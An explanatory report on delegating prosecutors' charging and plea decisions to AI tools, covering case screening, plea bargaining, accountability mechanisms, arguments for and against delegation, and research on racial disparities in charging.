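# Risks of Delegating Charging and Plea Decisions to AI Systems

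## What prosecutors decide and where AI tools enter

A prosecutor is a lawyer who brings criminal cases on behalf of the state. Police make arrests and collect evidence, and a judge or jury decides guilt if there is a trial. In between, the prosecutor decides whether to bring a case, which offences to charge, and what terms to offer the accused for pleading guilty. Lawyers call this latitude prosecutorial discretion.

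Prosecutors in several countries now use large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, to remove names from police reports, search hours of video, summarize case files and draft documents. A few systems propose what the prosecutor should decide. How a tool can affect a case depends on the stage at which prosecutors use it.

### From the arrest to the plea

In a hypothetical shoplifting case, a guard stops a man outside a shop with a jacket he has not paid for. They struggle briefly, the guard calls the police, and an officer arrests the man and writes a report. The report contains the guard's account, the price of the jacket, the man's explanation that he forgot he was wearing it, and the officer's observations. The officer sends it to the prosecutor's office with the shop's video, the body-camera recording and the man's criminal record.

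A prosecutor screens the case by reading the file to decide whether it should go any further. American offices set their own standards for screening. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models in policing, describes the two-part test used in England and Wales. The Crown Prosecution Service, which decides on the more serious charges there and leaves the rest to the police, first asks whether there is enough admissible and reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. It then asks whether the public interest requires a prosecution, considering factors such as the seriousness of the crime and the suspect's age and maturity. For the man with the jacket, the evidence question is mostly about intent, since someone who truly forgot has not stolen anything. The public interest question might depend mainly on the fact that he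 is nineteen and has a clean record.

The *charging decision* is the prosecutor's choice of whether to bring a criminal case and for which offences. A *declination* is a decision not to charge a case that the police have referred, and it normally ends the matter. In *diversion*, the prosecutor sends the accused to treatment, community work or a similar programme in place of ordinary prosecution.

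Screening affects a great many people, most of them accused of misdemeanours, the less serious class of offence in American law, which includes most shoplifting. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Examining Prosecution* (2025), Alexandra Natapoff of Harvard University reported that misdemeanours make up 80 percent of American criminal dockets and that prosecutors in some jurisdictions decline as few as 5 percent of them. Yet between 30 and 50 percent, depending on the place, are later dismissed. Natapoff attributes this to prosecutors too often filing whatever the police bring and putting off the real screening for weeks or months, during which the defendant may sit in jail or lose a job. She cautioned that the data are limited, but they suggest that many charging decisions already get very little thought, so software should be compared with actual practice rather than with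 an ideal prosecutor who weighs every file.

If the prosecutor goes ahead, they must then choose what to charge. In many American states the value of the goods separates a misdemeanour theft from a felony, the more serious class of offence, and earlier convictions can raise the grade. One prosecutor might ignore the struggle with the guard, another might add an assault charge, and a third might treat it as the force that turns a theft into a robbery. The same incident can therefore support charges with very different maximum sentences.

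The choice of charge also sets the starting point for a *plea bargain*, an agreement in which the defendant pleads guilty in return for fewer charges or a lighter sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Missouri v. Frye* (2012) shows how widely the possible outcomes can vary. Galin Frye had three convictions for driving with a revoked licence when police caught him doing it again, and Missouri charged him with a felony that carried up to four years in prison. The prosecutor sent his lawyer two offers. If Frye pleaded guilty to the felony, the prosecutor would recommend a three-year sentence with ten days to serve in jail and take no position on probation. If he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, the prosecutor would recommend 90 days. The lawyer never told Frye about the offers, and they expired. Frye later pleaded guilty to the felony without a deal and was sentenced to three years in prison.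 The Court held that defence lawyers must generally tell their clients about formal plea offers.

A case goes to trial only if the defendant refuses to plead guilty, and few defendants refuse. In *Frye* the Court put guilty pleas at 97 percent of federal convictions and 94 percent of state convictions. The federal share has since risen slightly, to 97.7 percent of 66,662 cases in fiscal year 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. It was 96.3 percent for fraud, theft and embezzlement and about three-quarters for murder. State figures are less precise. An American Bar Association task force put the state share at roughly 95 percent, according to Reason's *Rampant Plea Bargaining Is a Raw Deal for Defendants*. WGBH's *The vast majority of criminal cases end in plea bargains* (2023), citing the same task force's report, says fewer than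 3 percent of cases go to trial in Pennsylvania, Texas and New York. The shares of convictions exclude cases that prosecutors declined, diverted or dropped, so they don't show how most arrests end.

Some countries give prosecutors less discretion. Italy's constitution obliges them to prosecute, and German law imposes the same duty but lets them drop many minor cases.

### How much of the decision a tool takes

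*Artificial Intelligence Applications for Criminal Courts*, a 2020 brief from the Criminal Justice Testing and Evaluation Consortium aimed largely at American prosecutors, sorted most uses of AI into performing tasks and making decisions, with varying levels of AI involvement. A finer scale is more useful for charging and pleas, ranging from tools that leave nearly the whole decision to the prosecutor to tools that would leave the prosecutor none of it.

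1. Redacting the file. In California a program called bc2 hid signs of race from prosecutors in at least 119,030 cases in 2025, as Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, report.
2. Retrieving similar cases. Prosecutors in Salt Lake County, Utah, use AI research tools to find relevant past cases, according to KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence*, a news report from October 2026.
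3. Summarising the evidence. The public prosecution service of the United Arab Emirates has a "Virtual Prosecutor Assistant" that helps to analyse and summarise cases, Aletihad (2026) reported.
4. Scoring the person. A *risk score* is a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will be rearrested or miss court. Many American courts consult one, the Public Safety Assessment, when they decide whom to release before trial.
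5. Drafting the charging memo, the document that sets out the facts, the proposed offences and the reasons for them. The best-known example of AI drafting in a prosecutor's office concerns court papers, which come later in a case. Prosecutors in Nevada County, California, allegedly used generative AI that made up facts, according to CBS News' *Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*.
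6. Recommending the charge or the plea terms. A *charging recommendation* is software output that proposes whether to charge, with what, or on what plea terms. Shanghai's 206 system, which the city's police, prosecutors and courts share, comes close with the sentences it suggests on the basis of comparable cases.
7. Deciding alone. There is no public example from a prosecution service. The nearest thing is the small automatic penalty, such as the Dutch speeding fines that computers issue from camera images.

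AI tools for redaction, retrieval, summaries, risk scores and drafting are all in everyday use somewhere. Drafting has already caused problems. Johnson (2026) reported in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* that a California appeals court decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-based errors in four of the county's cases. Software that proposes an outcome is much rarer, and outside China most discussion of it is about the future. In an essay on the legal blog directory Practice Source, Schlegel, an American judge who writes about legal technology, imagines an office where a system sorts incoming cases overnight, assesses the strength of the evidence and produces charging recommendations with draft charges attached. Schlegel asks how free a prosecutor would feel to disagree, and what supervisors would think of one who disagreed often.

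The scale measures delegation, not harm. A redaction program that processes every felony file in a county may affect more people than a charging recommendation tool that one office tests on petty theft cases.

Offices that adopt these tools tend to stress that people still make the decisions. Sim Gill, the district attorney of Salt Lake County, told KSL that his office does not use AI to write court motions or make substantive legal decisions. The Emirati service presents its AI work as part of a framework that keeps humans responsible, according to the daily Emarat Al Youm (2026). Assurances like these cover the last two items on the list but are less helpful for summaries and drafts.

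### How a summary or a draft can settle a case

The Crown Prosecution Service uses a definition of AI, adopted by OECD countries, that lists "content" and "recommendations" as different kinds of output, but the two are hard to separate in a busy prosecutor's office.

In the jacket case, software might condense the file to a few lines: the man left without paying, ran when the guard called out, and fought when the guard caught him. Every word may be accurate, but the summary omits his claim that he forgot the jacket and the video of the guard grabbing him first. Although the summary proposes no charge, a prosecutor with dozens of files to clear will probably see a robbery in it, and will not see the facts that might have led to diversion. She makes the decision and signs it, but the software's choice of what to leave out has largely determined it.

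Calder and colleagues describe this path in detail for England and Wales. An omission or invented addition can make a weak case look strong, leading prosecutors to charge someone who should have faced no further action. It can also weaken a strong case, so that the suspect faces a lesser charge or none. In one of their examples, Hertfordshire Constabulary, an English police force, tested ADA, a tool that turns interviews into witness statements. One statement described a woman as having "average height and brown hair", although nobody had described her in the interview. A model's built-in safeguards can also remove a witness's swear words, even though the exact words may be needed to prove the offence.

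An early mistake can affect later decisions in a case. Police in England and Wales prepare a case summary, known as form MG5, before the charging decision, and the same summary becomes the basis of the prosecution's case if the defendant pleads guilty. Defence lawyers also judge the strength of a case from the evidence the prosecution sends them, so a mistake in that evidence can shape their advice on whether to plead guilty. At trial, a witness might correct the mistake under questioning. No witness is questioned after a guilty plea, and nearly every conviction in the United States comes from one.

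No one knows how often any of this happens. Calder and colleagues list 17 kinds of risk and 42 examples of their possible effects, but do not try to measure how often they occur. They also point out that human note-takers leave things out, and that using a tool may make people more alert to omissions. An imperfect tool is sometimes better than the realistic alternative, as when nobody has weeks to watch a mass of video and the choice is between a search that misses some frames and no search.

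Gill gives the example of a 45-minute call with five officers, which can leave nearly four hours of body-camera video. The software points to the moments that may matter, and he says he then watches those himself. His review checks what the software found but does little to catch what it missed, because nobody watches the rest.

Whoever writes the first draft of a charging memo chooses the offence in the heading, the order of the facts and the reasons given. An editor can easily correct a wrong date, but it is harder to notice that the memo leaves out diversion or that a lesser charge would have fitted the same facts. Psychologists call the pull of the first number or proposal on the final decision *anchoring*, and the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking *automation bias*. An AI draft encourages both, even if the office bars AI from making recommendations.

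### What delegation could change

A human signature on the charging document is therefore weak evidence that a human made the decision. A more useful question is which values and accountability mechanisms of human prosecutorial discretion would survive if software recommended charges and plea terms. The values include mercy and treating like cases alike. The mechanisms include a supervisor's review and, in most American counties, the next election for district attorney.

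A recommendation could affect each of these values in one of three ways. It would *preserve* the value if the value still worked as before, and *erode* it if the value worked less well. It would make the value *invisible* if someone were still deciding on it, but where nobody could see or contest the decision.

Software can preserve mercy for the man with the jacket, provided the prosecutor still learns that he is nineteen with no record and diverts him as readily as she would have without it. But if she must write a justification each time she departs from the recommended charge, and so departs less often, mercy is eroded. The system's designers might also decide that no theft with a struggle should ever be a candidate for diversion. That would be a policy on mercy, perhaps a defensible one, but voters would not have heard of it and the man's lawyer would not think to look for it in a program's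 settings.

Human discretion is hardly transparent either. At the same National Academies workshop, Steven Raphael, a researcher who works with prosecutors' data, said that information on plea bargaining is so scarce that a record of first offers alone would be very informative. Software that logged every proposed charge and every offer could supply that record, but it would improve transparency only for those allowed to read it.

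## What discretion is for, and who answers for it

American prosecutors must seek justice, but the law gives them little further guidance. Henderson (2019), in *Should Robots Prosecute and Defend?*, contrasts this with the job of a defence lawyer, who serves one client's interests within the limits of the law. The American Bar Association's standards for prosecutors, which Henderson cites, list sixteen factors that may bear on a charging decision, and prosecutors may consider others. Scholars also disagree about the prosecutor's role. Bellin, in *Theories of Prosecution* (2020), criticises the instruction to do justice and argues that prosecutors should see themselves as servants of the law. This vagueness is a practical problem for anyone building a charging tool, who must decide what it should aim for.

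### The values behind discretion

Mercy is the most familiar reason for giving prosecutors discretion. In *Prosecutorial Guidelines*, Pfaff retells a story from Adam Foss, a former Boston prosecutor. Foss was barely two years out of law school when he got the case of a young man who had stolen several computers from a large retailer. Instead of charging him, Foss arranged for him to make amends to the store. Several years later they met at a party, and the man said he now had a management job at a bank, which a criminal record would have ruled out.

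Prosecutors also use discretion to keep charges proportionate to the wrong done. Criminal codes are broad, and Pfaff counts about 20 forms of assault in New York's alone. Henderson argues that American law criminalises so much, and punishes it so severely, that people expect prosecutors to turn down many cases they could win.

Prosecutors choose which cases to bring because they would run out of time and money if they pursued every one. In a 1940 speech that Henderson quotes, Attorney General Robert Jackson told federal prosecutors that a police force that strictly enforced the traffic laws would have to arrest half the drivers in town on any given morning. He said prosecutors had to pick the cases with the most flagrant offences, the greatest public harm and the most certain proof.

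Discretion also leaves room for local democratic choice. Bellin describes two district attorneys, Larry Krasner in Philadelphia and Cyrus Vance in Manhattan, who announced that their offices would stop enforcing marijuana possession laws. *Why Attacks on Prosecutorial Discretion are Attacks on Democracy* (2024), by staff of the advocacy group Fair and Just Prosecution, places such reform policies in a tradition more than 150 years old and argues that local communities should decide whether to keep them.

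Equal treatment means handling similar cases alike and ignoring characteristics such as race and religion. It is the only value on this list that the U.S. Constitution directly protects, although courts rarely enforce it against prosecutors.

Finally, prosecutors can refuse cases that rest on unlawful or unfair policing. Natapoff, in *Misdemeanor Declination* (2024), treats this as a separation of powers within the executive branch, to which both police and prosecutors belong. Police make about ten million arrests a year in the United States, but only prosecutors are supposed to decide which arrested people become defendants. After an illegal search, for example, a prosecutor can decline the case before charges are filed.

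Natapoff finds that this check is weak for minor offences. Prosecutors decline about a quarter of felony cases on average, a far larger share than for misdemeanours. In Iowa in 2008 they declined less than half a percent of the simplest misdemeanours. The many later dismissals suggest that the low rate was not simply the result of good arrests.

### Where the values conflict

Pfaff calls the Foss story both heartwarming and terrifying. The young man got his second chance because Foss was the one who opened his file, and a colleague with stricter instructions or in a worse mood might have charged him. Such mercy is hard to reconcile with equal treatment, especially since Baughman and Lillquist (2024) report that most of the variation in one national study of prosecutors was inexplicable. Foss was also guessing, because he had no training in predicting who would reoffend, and the man could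 have gone on to hurt someone.

Local choice conflicts with equal treatment too. If one county stops prosecuting marijuana possession and the next county doesn't, two people caught with the same amount face different consequences because of where police stopped them. Local choice can also conflict with attention to the individual case, since a blanket policy decides the outcome before anyone reads the file. In an opinion article for Law360, Levin suggests a compromise in which prosecutors seek a public mandate for such policies, make sure someone still considers every police report, and offer meaningful alternatives to prosecution.

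Saving resources can undermine the check on police. Prosecutors save time on the first day when they postpone screening misdemeanours, but Natapoff notes that courts, jails and public defenders then spend resources on cases that end in dismissal.

A charging tool can't avoid these conflicts. If its designers train it on an office's past decisions, it will copy whatever balance the office struck, including any habit of accepting weak arrests. If they write new rules, they have to choose how much weight a clean record should carry against, say, a struggle with a shop guard. Human prosecutors make the same choice, usually without writing it down.

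### Elections and supervisors

Voters can judge a district attorney's announced policy, such as a refusal to prosecute marijuana possession, but they rarely learn about ordinary cases. Pfaff argues that elections also push prosecutors toward harshness. If a prosecutor shows leniency and the person commits a violent crime, an election opponent can name the victim, but nobody can easily identify a prisoner who would have stayed out of trouble if released sooner. Prosecutors also have a financial incentive to charge felonies, which can save their county money because states pay for prison while counties pay for jail and probation.

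Pfaff's study of felony filings in 34 states from 1994 to 2008 is consistent with this account. Arrests fell, yet the chance that an arrest led to a felony case nearly doubled. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of elections, and Pfaff also points to staffing. The number of American line prosecutors, who handle individual cases, grew from 20,000 to 30,000 between 1990 and 2007.

Supervisors can see more than voters can, and they can read the file, ask for reasons and change the decision before it harms anyone. Each office decides how much they do this. Foss had little or no guidance from his superiors. Natapoff writes that offices typically give misdemeanour charging to their least experienced lawyers, who often decide within minutes or seconds. In about a dozen states, police can file or prosecute some of their own misdemeanour cases.

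Pfaff wants states to adopt charging and plea bargaining guidelines that legally bind county prosecutors. Such guidelines could make decisions more consistent without AI, so a fair test of a charging tool would compare it with a good written guideline as well as with unguided prosecutors.

### Grand juries and judges

A grand jury is a group of citizens who decide in private whether the evidence justifies a charge. Federal prosecutors generally need its approval, called an indictment, to charge a felony, but many states let prosecutors file felony charges without one. The threshold is *probable cause*, or reasonable grounds to believe the person committed a crime. A conviction requires far stronger proof. Grand jurors usually hear only the prosecution's side, and in *United States v. Williams* (1992) the Supreme Court held that federal prosecutors have no general duty to show grand jurors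 evidence that favours the suspect.

A grand jury can approve an unfounded case, as in *United States v. David C. Hearn* (Superior Court of the District of Columbia, 2026). In July 2026 federal prosecutors obtained an indictment against Hearn for felony destruction of property, accusing him of damaging the lining of the Reflecting Pool at the Lincoln Memorial. A few weeks later they recognised that no crime had occurred. A contractor had installed the lining badly, and Hearn's actions had not affected the pool's value. One case does not show how often this happens, and grand juries do sometimes refuse to indict, as one in Washington did in August 2025 when prosecutors sought a felony assault charge against a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer. But grand jurors depend on what the prosecutor presents, so they would be poorly placed to notice that an AI summary had left something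 out.

Judge Todd Edelman granted the prosecutors' request to dismiss the Hearn case. He then had to decide whether they could file it again, which judges nearly always allow. President Trump had attacked the dismissal, demanded that prosecutors bring the case back and publicly considered firing the U.S. Attorney. Edelman wrote that an ordinary dismissal would not account for these exceptional circumstances. The prosecutors had corrected their own mistake, and the president, who is at the top of their chain of command, was pressing them to undo the correction.

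Judges have much less power over the decision to charge. Brown (2016), in *Judicial Power to Regulate Plea Bargaining*, traces this to a Supreme Court doctrine that gives the executive branch exclusive authority over whether to prosecute. Federal courts have held this view for only about a century, and many states once had private prosecutors and some judicial oversight. In the 1970s lower courts began to supervise the fairness of plea bargaining, but Supreme Court decisions removed the basis for it. Today a judge who accepts a guilty plea must check that the defendant understands the rights he is giving up and that the plea has a factual basis, but doesn't ask whether a lesser charge would have been wiser.

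*Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978) is the best-known example of that restraint. Kentucky prosecutors charged Paul Hayes with passing a forged cheque for $88.30, which carried two to ten years in prison. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty and said that if he refused, he would seek a new indictment under the state's habitual offender law, which carried a mandatory life sentence. Hayes refused, was indicted under that law and received a life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence five to four. It said that the choice of charge generally rests with the prosecutor as long as he has probable cause.

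The Court's defenders argue that closer review would slow busy courts to a halt. Brown answers that England regulates bargaining more tightly and still has very high guilty plea rates, as American courts did before the Supreme Court closed off review.

### Claims of selective and vindictive prosecution

The Constitution also prohibits *selective prosecution*, which means choosing a defendant because of something like race or religion, and *vindictive prosecution*, which means punishing someone for using a legal right. Both are hard to prove because the evidence is mostly in the prosecutor's files.

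In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants in Los Angeles facing federal crack cocaine charges asked to see the government's charging records. They showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 crack cases the federal public defender's office had closed in 1991. The Supreme Court said this wasn't enough to get the records. They also needed some evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar people of other races and had not. But the names of people whom prosecutors never charged are especially hard for defendants to obtain.

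Defendants have recently had more success with claims of vindictiveness. In *United States of America v. Kilmar Armando Abrego Garcia*, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee dismissed human smuggling charges against a man who had successfully challenged his deportation to El Salvador. Crenshaw ruled in May 2026 that the government would not have brought the case without that lawsuit (Bloomberg Government, *Abrego Garcia Wins Dismissal of US Human-Smuggling Case*, 2026). Homeland Security had known about the traffic stop behind the charges for more than two years but began investigating in earnest only after a court ordered his return, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The government appealed, and argued in August that Crenshaw had misread public statements by Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general.

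The threat of disclosure can be enough to end a case. *The Justice Department's Abandoned Frog Embryo Smuggling Case* (Schumer, 2026) describes the prosecution of Kseniia Petrova, a Harvard scientist accused of smuggling frog embryos into the country. A judge found some evidence of vindictive and selective prosecution and ordered prosecutors to hand over records of how and why they had charged her. They dropped the case in November 2026, citing "resource costs". Schumer counts Petrova among at least four defendants during Trump's second term whose evidence has met that threshold. These cases are unusual and highly publicized, and they offer little hope to someone facing an ordinary theft charge.

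A charging tool could affect claims of both selective and vindictive prosecution. Its logs might finally give defendants like Armstrong a set of similar cases to compare, if a court let them see it. But vindictiveness could become harder to prove. Once a defendant shows a realistic likelihood of it, the government must rebut the presumption of vindictiveness, as Law & Crime notes in its account of the Abrego Garcia ruling. A prosecutor could then point to software that had recommended the same charge. A court would have to ask who chose to run the defendant's file and what they typed into the system.

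### Lawsuits and professional discipline

A person who was wrongfully prosecuted usually can't sue the prosecutor for damages. Paul Imbler spent years in prison for murder before a federal court overturned his conviction. He sued the prosecutor, Richard Pachtman, alleging among other things that Pachtman had knowingly used false testimony. In *Imbler v. Pachtman* (1976), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors have absolute immunity when they start a prosecution and present the state's case. The Court feared that lawsuits would make prosecutors timid and take up their time.

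The Court later extended this protection to some management decisions. In *Van de Kamp v. Goldstein* (2009), it barred a suit against supervisors who had allegedly failed to train prosecutors and to set up a system for sharing information about jailhouse informants. The same immunity would probably protect a district attorney sued for choosing a bad charging tool. Natapoff proposes removing absolute immunity from prosecutors who passively turn arrests into charges, and the reasoning would apply just as well to those who passively accept a program's proposals.

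In *Imbler* the Court pointed to professional discipline as a remaining safeguard. Ethics rules forbid a prosecutor to pursue a charge that he knows lacks probable cause, and the bar can suspend or revoke a lawyer's licence. Discipline is most useful against misconduct that outsiders can verify, such as a fake citation, which anyone with access to a law library can expose. National Law Review's *Prosecutors Urgently Need AI Expertise, Guidance, and Tools* (2026) notes that the Georgia Supreme Court disciplined a prosecutor whose misuse of AI had led to fake and misleading citations, and that another prosecutor resigned after filing a brief with invented quotations. A charge that is lawful but needlessly harsh breaks no rule, so prosecutors would seldom be disciplined for accepting one from an AI system.

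### Review of declinations in England and Germany

Victims in the United States have almost no way to challenge a prosecutor's decision not to charge. England and Wales have had a Victims' Right to Review scheme since 2013. It followed *R v Killick* (2011), in which the Court of Appeal said that victims should be able to seek a review without going to court. Under the scheme, a victim can ask the Crown Prosecution Service to reconsider a decision not to charge or to end a case. A prosecutor who had no part in the decision looks at it first, and if the victim is still dissatisfied, a separate unit can review the case afresh. The victim can then seek judicial review, although judges intervene sparingly.

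German law gives courts a more direct role. A victim first complains to a more senior prosecutor's office and can then apply to a higher regional court. If the court finds enough evidence, it orders prosecutors to bring charges. The procedure doesn't cover cases that prosecutors drop because the offence is minor, so they keep much of their room for mercy.

Both systems help people who want a prosecution, but not a defendant who thinks the charge is too severe. They also work poorly for offences such as drug possession, where there may be no victim to complain.

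Who can complain also affects how designers would build a tool. Morse (2019), in *When Robots Make Legal Mistakes*, argues that people will challenge a government system that enforces the law too strictly but are unlikely to challenge one that enforces it too little. Governments might therefore let their systems become more lenient to avoid disputes. But American defendants have so few ways to contest a charging decision that this incentive would be weak, and election pressure might favor stricter charging.

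### The case for delegation

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve the Fairness and Equity of Government* (Avery, Agha and colleagues, 2020) contains one of the most detailed proposals for AI in charging and plea decisions. The proposal uses anchoring deliberately. An office would train statistical models on its past cases and show prosecutors three predictions: how the office would have treated this defendant in the past, how it would treat him under a chosen definition of fairness, and how it would treat him if he belonged to the majority racial group. The last two would give prosecutors a fairer starting point than their own first impression.

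The researchers tried this on felony retail theft cases charged in a large city between 2011 and 2016. Their models predicted whether a defendant would receive a reduced charge through a plea bargain. The data lacked criminal histories and detailed descriptions of the crimes, which matter a great deal to prosecutors. The study therefore shows how an office might build such a system, but not whether it would make real decisions fairer. Even accurately predicting how prosecutors would have treated a white defendant can't correct for police who arrest Black shoplifters more readily than white ones.

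One attraction of a single model is consistency. The outcome for the next young man with a stolen computer wouldn't depend on which prosecutor opened his file. But a model's mistake would affect every similar case, not just one prosecutor's caseload. Avery and colleagues also say that offices should discourage prosecutors from consistently ignoring the system. That would make outcomes more uniform, but it would also prevent some acts of mercy.

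A second argument is that software is easier to test than a prosecutor. An office can run the same file a hundred times, changing only the defendant's race, and nobody has to guess at hidden motives. Avery and colleagues recommend publishing the code and as much of the data as privacy allows, reporting results every quarter, and letting people contest errors and present mitigating information. Their proposal assumes that the office can state a model's purpose and inputs in advance. A large language model has no short list of rules to publish, so outsiders would have to rely much more on repeated tests.

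Defenders of AI also point out how little anyone knows about existing decisions. Besiki Kutateladze, who works with prosecutors' offices on their data, makes this case in the Gordon Institute's *AI Is Here to Stay. Prosecutors Should Adopt Its Metrics Prowess*. He cites Cook County, Illinois, where misdemeanours went to court without prosecutor review. He argues that software that flagged cases likely to be dismissed would be better than no review. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform*, makes a related point about New York, where reforms often ask overworked staff to examine cases more closely and consider more alternatives. These are good arguments for using AI to find cases that deserve a second look, but weaker ones for letting it recommend charges in offices that already screen carefully.

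*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes judging a machine by the quality of its output, for example by comparing a program with ten average human performers. The essay is about judges, and charging is harder to score this way. Experienced prosecutors could rate anonymous charging memos from people and machines, but the top-rated memo might just be the most persuasive argument for a charge that nobody should have brought.

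Henderson takes the idea of robot prosecutors furthest, assuming that AI will eventually match human intelligence in every area. He sees no reason in principle to insist on human defence lawyers. He treats prosecutors differently because they judge people when they decide whom to spare. In earlier work with Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Henderson argued that democracy requires such judgments to be *role-reversible*, meaning that the person judging could one day be the person judged. A prosecutor can imagine facing a charge herself, while a machine will never face one. Henderson thinks this is a real reason to keep humans in the role, but he allows that the benefits of machines might outweigh it.

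He also considers having the human and the machine decide together. In one version, both must approve a prosecution, so either can stop it. In another, the human can charge against the machine's advice but must publish a written justification. He asks whether a prosecutor who declines a case the machine recommended charging should have to justify that too. The first requirement gives prosecutors a reason to hesitate before bringing a weak case, but the second would make mercy more work than prosecution.

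### The case against delegation

The main objections would matter less if AI got charging decisions right, but it isn't clear what that would mean. A model could perfectly predict the chance of a conviction, or what a particular office would normally do, and the prosecutor still wouldn't know whether the man with the jacket deserves a criminal record. That question has no agreed answer to check a model against, because reasonable people weigh the values differently.

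Andrews and McCants (2026), in *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, begin with a case where better accuracy would clearly help. In Albuquerque in June 2021, someone in a fleeing car shot at a sheriff's deputy. A dashboard camera recorded the gunfire but didn't show the shooter. Andrews and McCants say that if ChatGPT and Claude are asked to write a charging memo from a news report of the incident, one may recommend attempted murder and the other aggravated assault. Each will probably also invent facts, such as body camera footage. Invented evidence is a serious problem, but better models and checking could remove it. The disagreement over the charge is weaker evidence of a problem, since two human prosecutors might disagree in the same way, and a news report is a much weaker basis for a decision than a case file.

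Andrews and McCants think that an office that relies on AI would lose the ability to justify its own decisions, even correct ones, and that worrying about mistakes distracts from this deeper problem. A prosecutor works out which law governs, what the evidence proves and how the office should use its authority, and she can defend each step. Andrews and McCants argue that AI output comes with no audit trail showing which authorities governed its conclusion.

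This objection would hold even if the model were perfectly accurate, because a defendant is owed a reason as well as a correct result. It also applies to many human decisions. A junior prosecutor who approves a misdemeanour charge in thirty seconds leaves no record of her reasons either, but a supervisor can ask her for them, and she can take the blame if her answer is poor. A language model can write out reasons on request, citing the relevant statute and the evidence for each element of the offence, but those reasons may not be what produced the recommendation. They could still be useful if a prosecutor checked every step and adopted the reasoning as her own. The decision would then be hers, though much of the promised time saving would be lost.

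Another worry is that delegation makes it unclear who is responsible for a decision. If a tool recommends a robbery charge that no sensible prosecutor would bring, the prosecutor can say she followed the office's system, the supervisor can say he bought a well-reviewed product, and the company can say that humans made the final decision. A more accurate tool would make such cases rarer, but it wouldn't settle who should answer for them. Police, screening prosecutors and trial prosecutors can already blame one another in the same way. An office can reduce the problem by naming one person who must answer for each decision, though that person would still have absolute immunity from lawsuits.

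Delegation can also move policy from elected officials to vendors. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) warns that thousands of underfunded criminal justice agencies lack the expertise to evaluate the AI tools that vendors market directly to them. A related argument about judges, published in Lawfare, is that deciding how to frame a question for an AI system and what instructions to give it takes moral and political judgment. In a prosecutor's office, a company's engineers could end up making that judgment when they choose a tool's default settings. Voters could not remove those engineers, and the district attorney might not know what they had chosen.

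Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because someone must first decide what the model should be accurate about. Human prosecutors also learn policies that voters never see, mostly from senior colleagues, but those colleagues work for an elected official who can overrule them. The risk depends heavily on the contract with the vendor. A district attorney who set the tool's rules, published them and could change them without the vendor's permission would keep control of policy, and might even have more control than before.

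Some critics object to the use of AI whatever the safeguards. In the Center for Justice Innovation's *A Line in the Sand* (2025), Sara Friedman of the Council of State Governments Justice Center says that the criminal legal system takes away people's liberty and "shouldn't be using AI to do this". On its own, this is more a conviction than an argument, but Henderson's idea of role reversal is one possible reason for it. Henderson argues that people need protection from the prosecution itself as well as from a bad verdict, so it isn't enough that a human judge or jury has the last word. The high rate of guilty pleas strengthens this point, because most convicted defendants never put their case to a jury, and the prosecutor may be the last person with a real chance to let them go.

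## What court records show about unequal charging

The obvious source of training data for a charging tool is past cases from a prosecutor's office, and researchers have long searched the same kind of records for unequal treatment. They distinguish between a *disparity*, which is any difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause, and *discrimination*, which is the part of a disparity that comes from group membership itself when the case is otherwise the same. Disparities are easy to find in court records, but discrimination is much harder to measure, and researchers with good data disagree about how much of it comes from prosecutors.

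### What happens before the records begin

Court records start with an arrest, so they leave out people who committed the same offense but weren't arrested. In North Carolina, Black residents are nine times as likely as white residents to be arrested for drug possession, although the two groups report similar rates of drug use, according to *Prosecutors, Race, and the Criminal Pipeline* (Shaffer, 2023). A researcher who had only court records might find that prosecutors treated everyone alike after arrest, and would miss most of the inequality. Statisticians call this problem *selection bias*, which means that the cases in the data are not a fair sample of the conduct the researcher wants to study.

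Selection bias can also make court records misleading about prosecutors. If police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, a fair prosecutor will drop more of their cases, and the records will make her look lenient toward Black defendants. If she instead drops cases at the same rate regardless of race, she will look fair, even though she is accepting weaker evidence against Black defendants.

Court databases typically include the charge and the outcome, but they rarely contain information about the strength of the evidence, such as whether witnesses cooperated. Prosecutors whom Shaffer surveyed estimated that witnesses refuse to cooperate in 41 percent of cases with Black defendants and 30 percent of cases with white defendants.

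Researchers try to get around these gaps by comparing people with similar case files, and the results depend heavily on which factors they hold constant. Many sentencing studies compare people convicted of similar crimes. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, object that this leaves out any disparity that arose in charging or plea bargaining. If prosecutors charge Black defendants with robbery and white defendants with theft for the same act, comparing only people convicted of robbery will hide the difference. Comparing people arrested for the same offence solves that problem but still hides any bias in the arrests, which is an example of what Shaffer calls "controlling away" past bias.

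### Mandatory minimum charges in federal court

*Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences* (Rehavi and Starr, 2014) linked the records of four federal agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentence. The main sample was 36,659 Black and white men, all U.S. citizens, arrested between 2006 and 2008 for violent, property, weapons or regulatory offences. The main analysis excluded drug cases because the data on initial charges did not include drug quantity.

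They paid particular attention to charges with a mandatory minimum, the lowest sentence a judge can normally impose. In one example, police find a gun in the car that took a burglar to the scene. The prosecutor can argue that the burglar carried the gun during a violent crime, which would add at least five years to his sentence. A more lenient prosecutor might "swallow the gun" and charge only the burglary.

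Prosecutors filed a mandatory minimum charge against 7.5 percent of the white men in the sample and 16.4 percent of the Black men. Some of that gap came from differences in arrest offences and criminal records. After adjusting for these and for age, education and federal district, Rehavi and Starr estimated a rate of 12.4 percent for a Black man comparable to the average white man. His odds of facing such a charge were 1.75 times as high as the white man's. There was almost no gap in whether prosecutors filed any charge, which they did in about 98 percent of cases for both groups.

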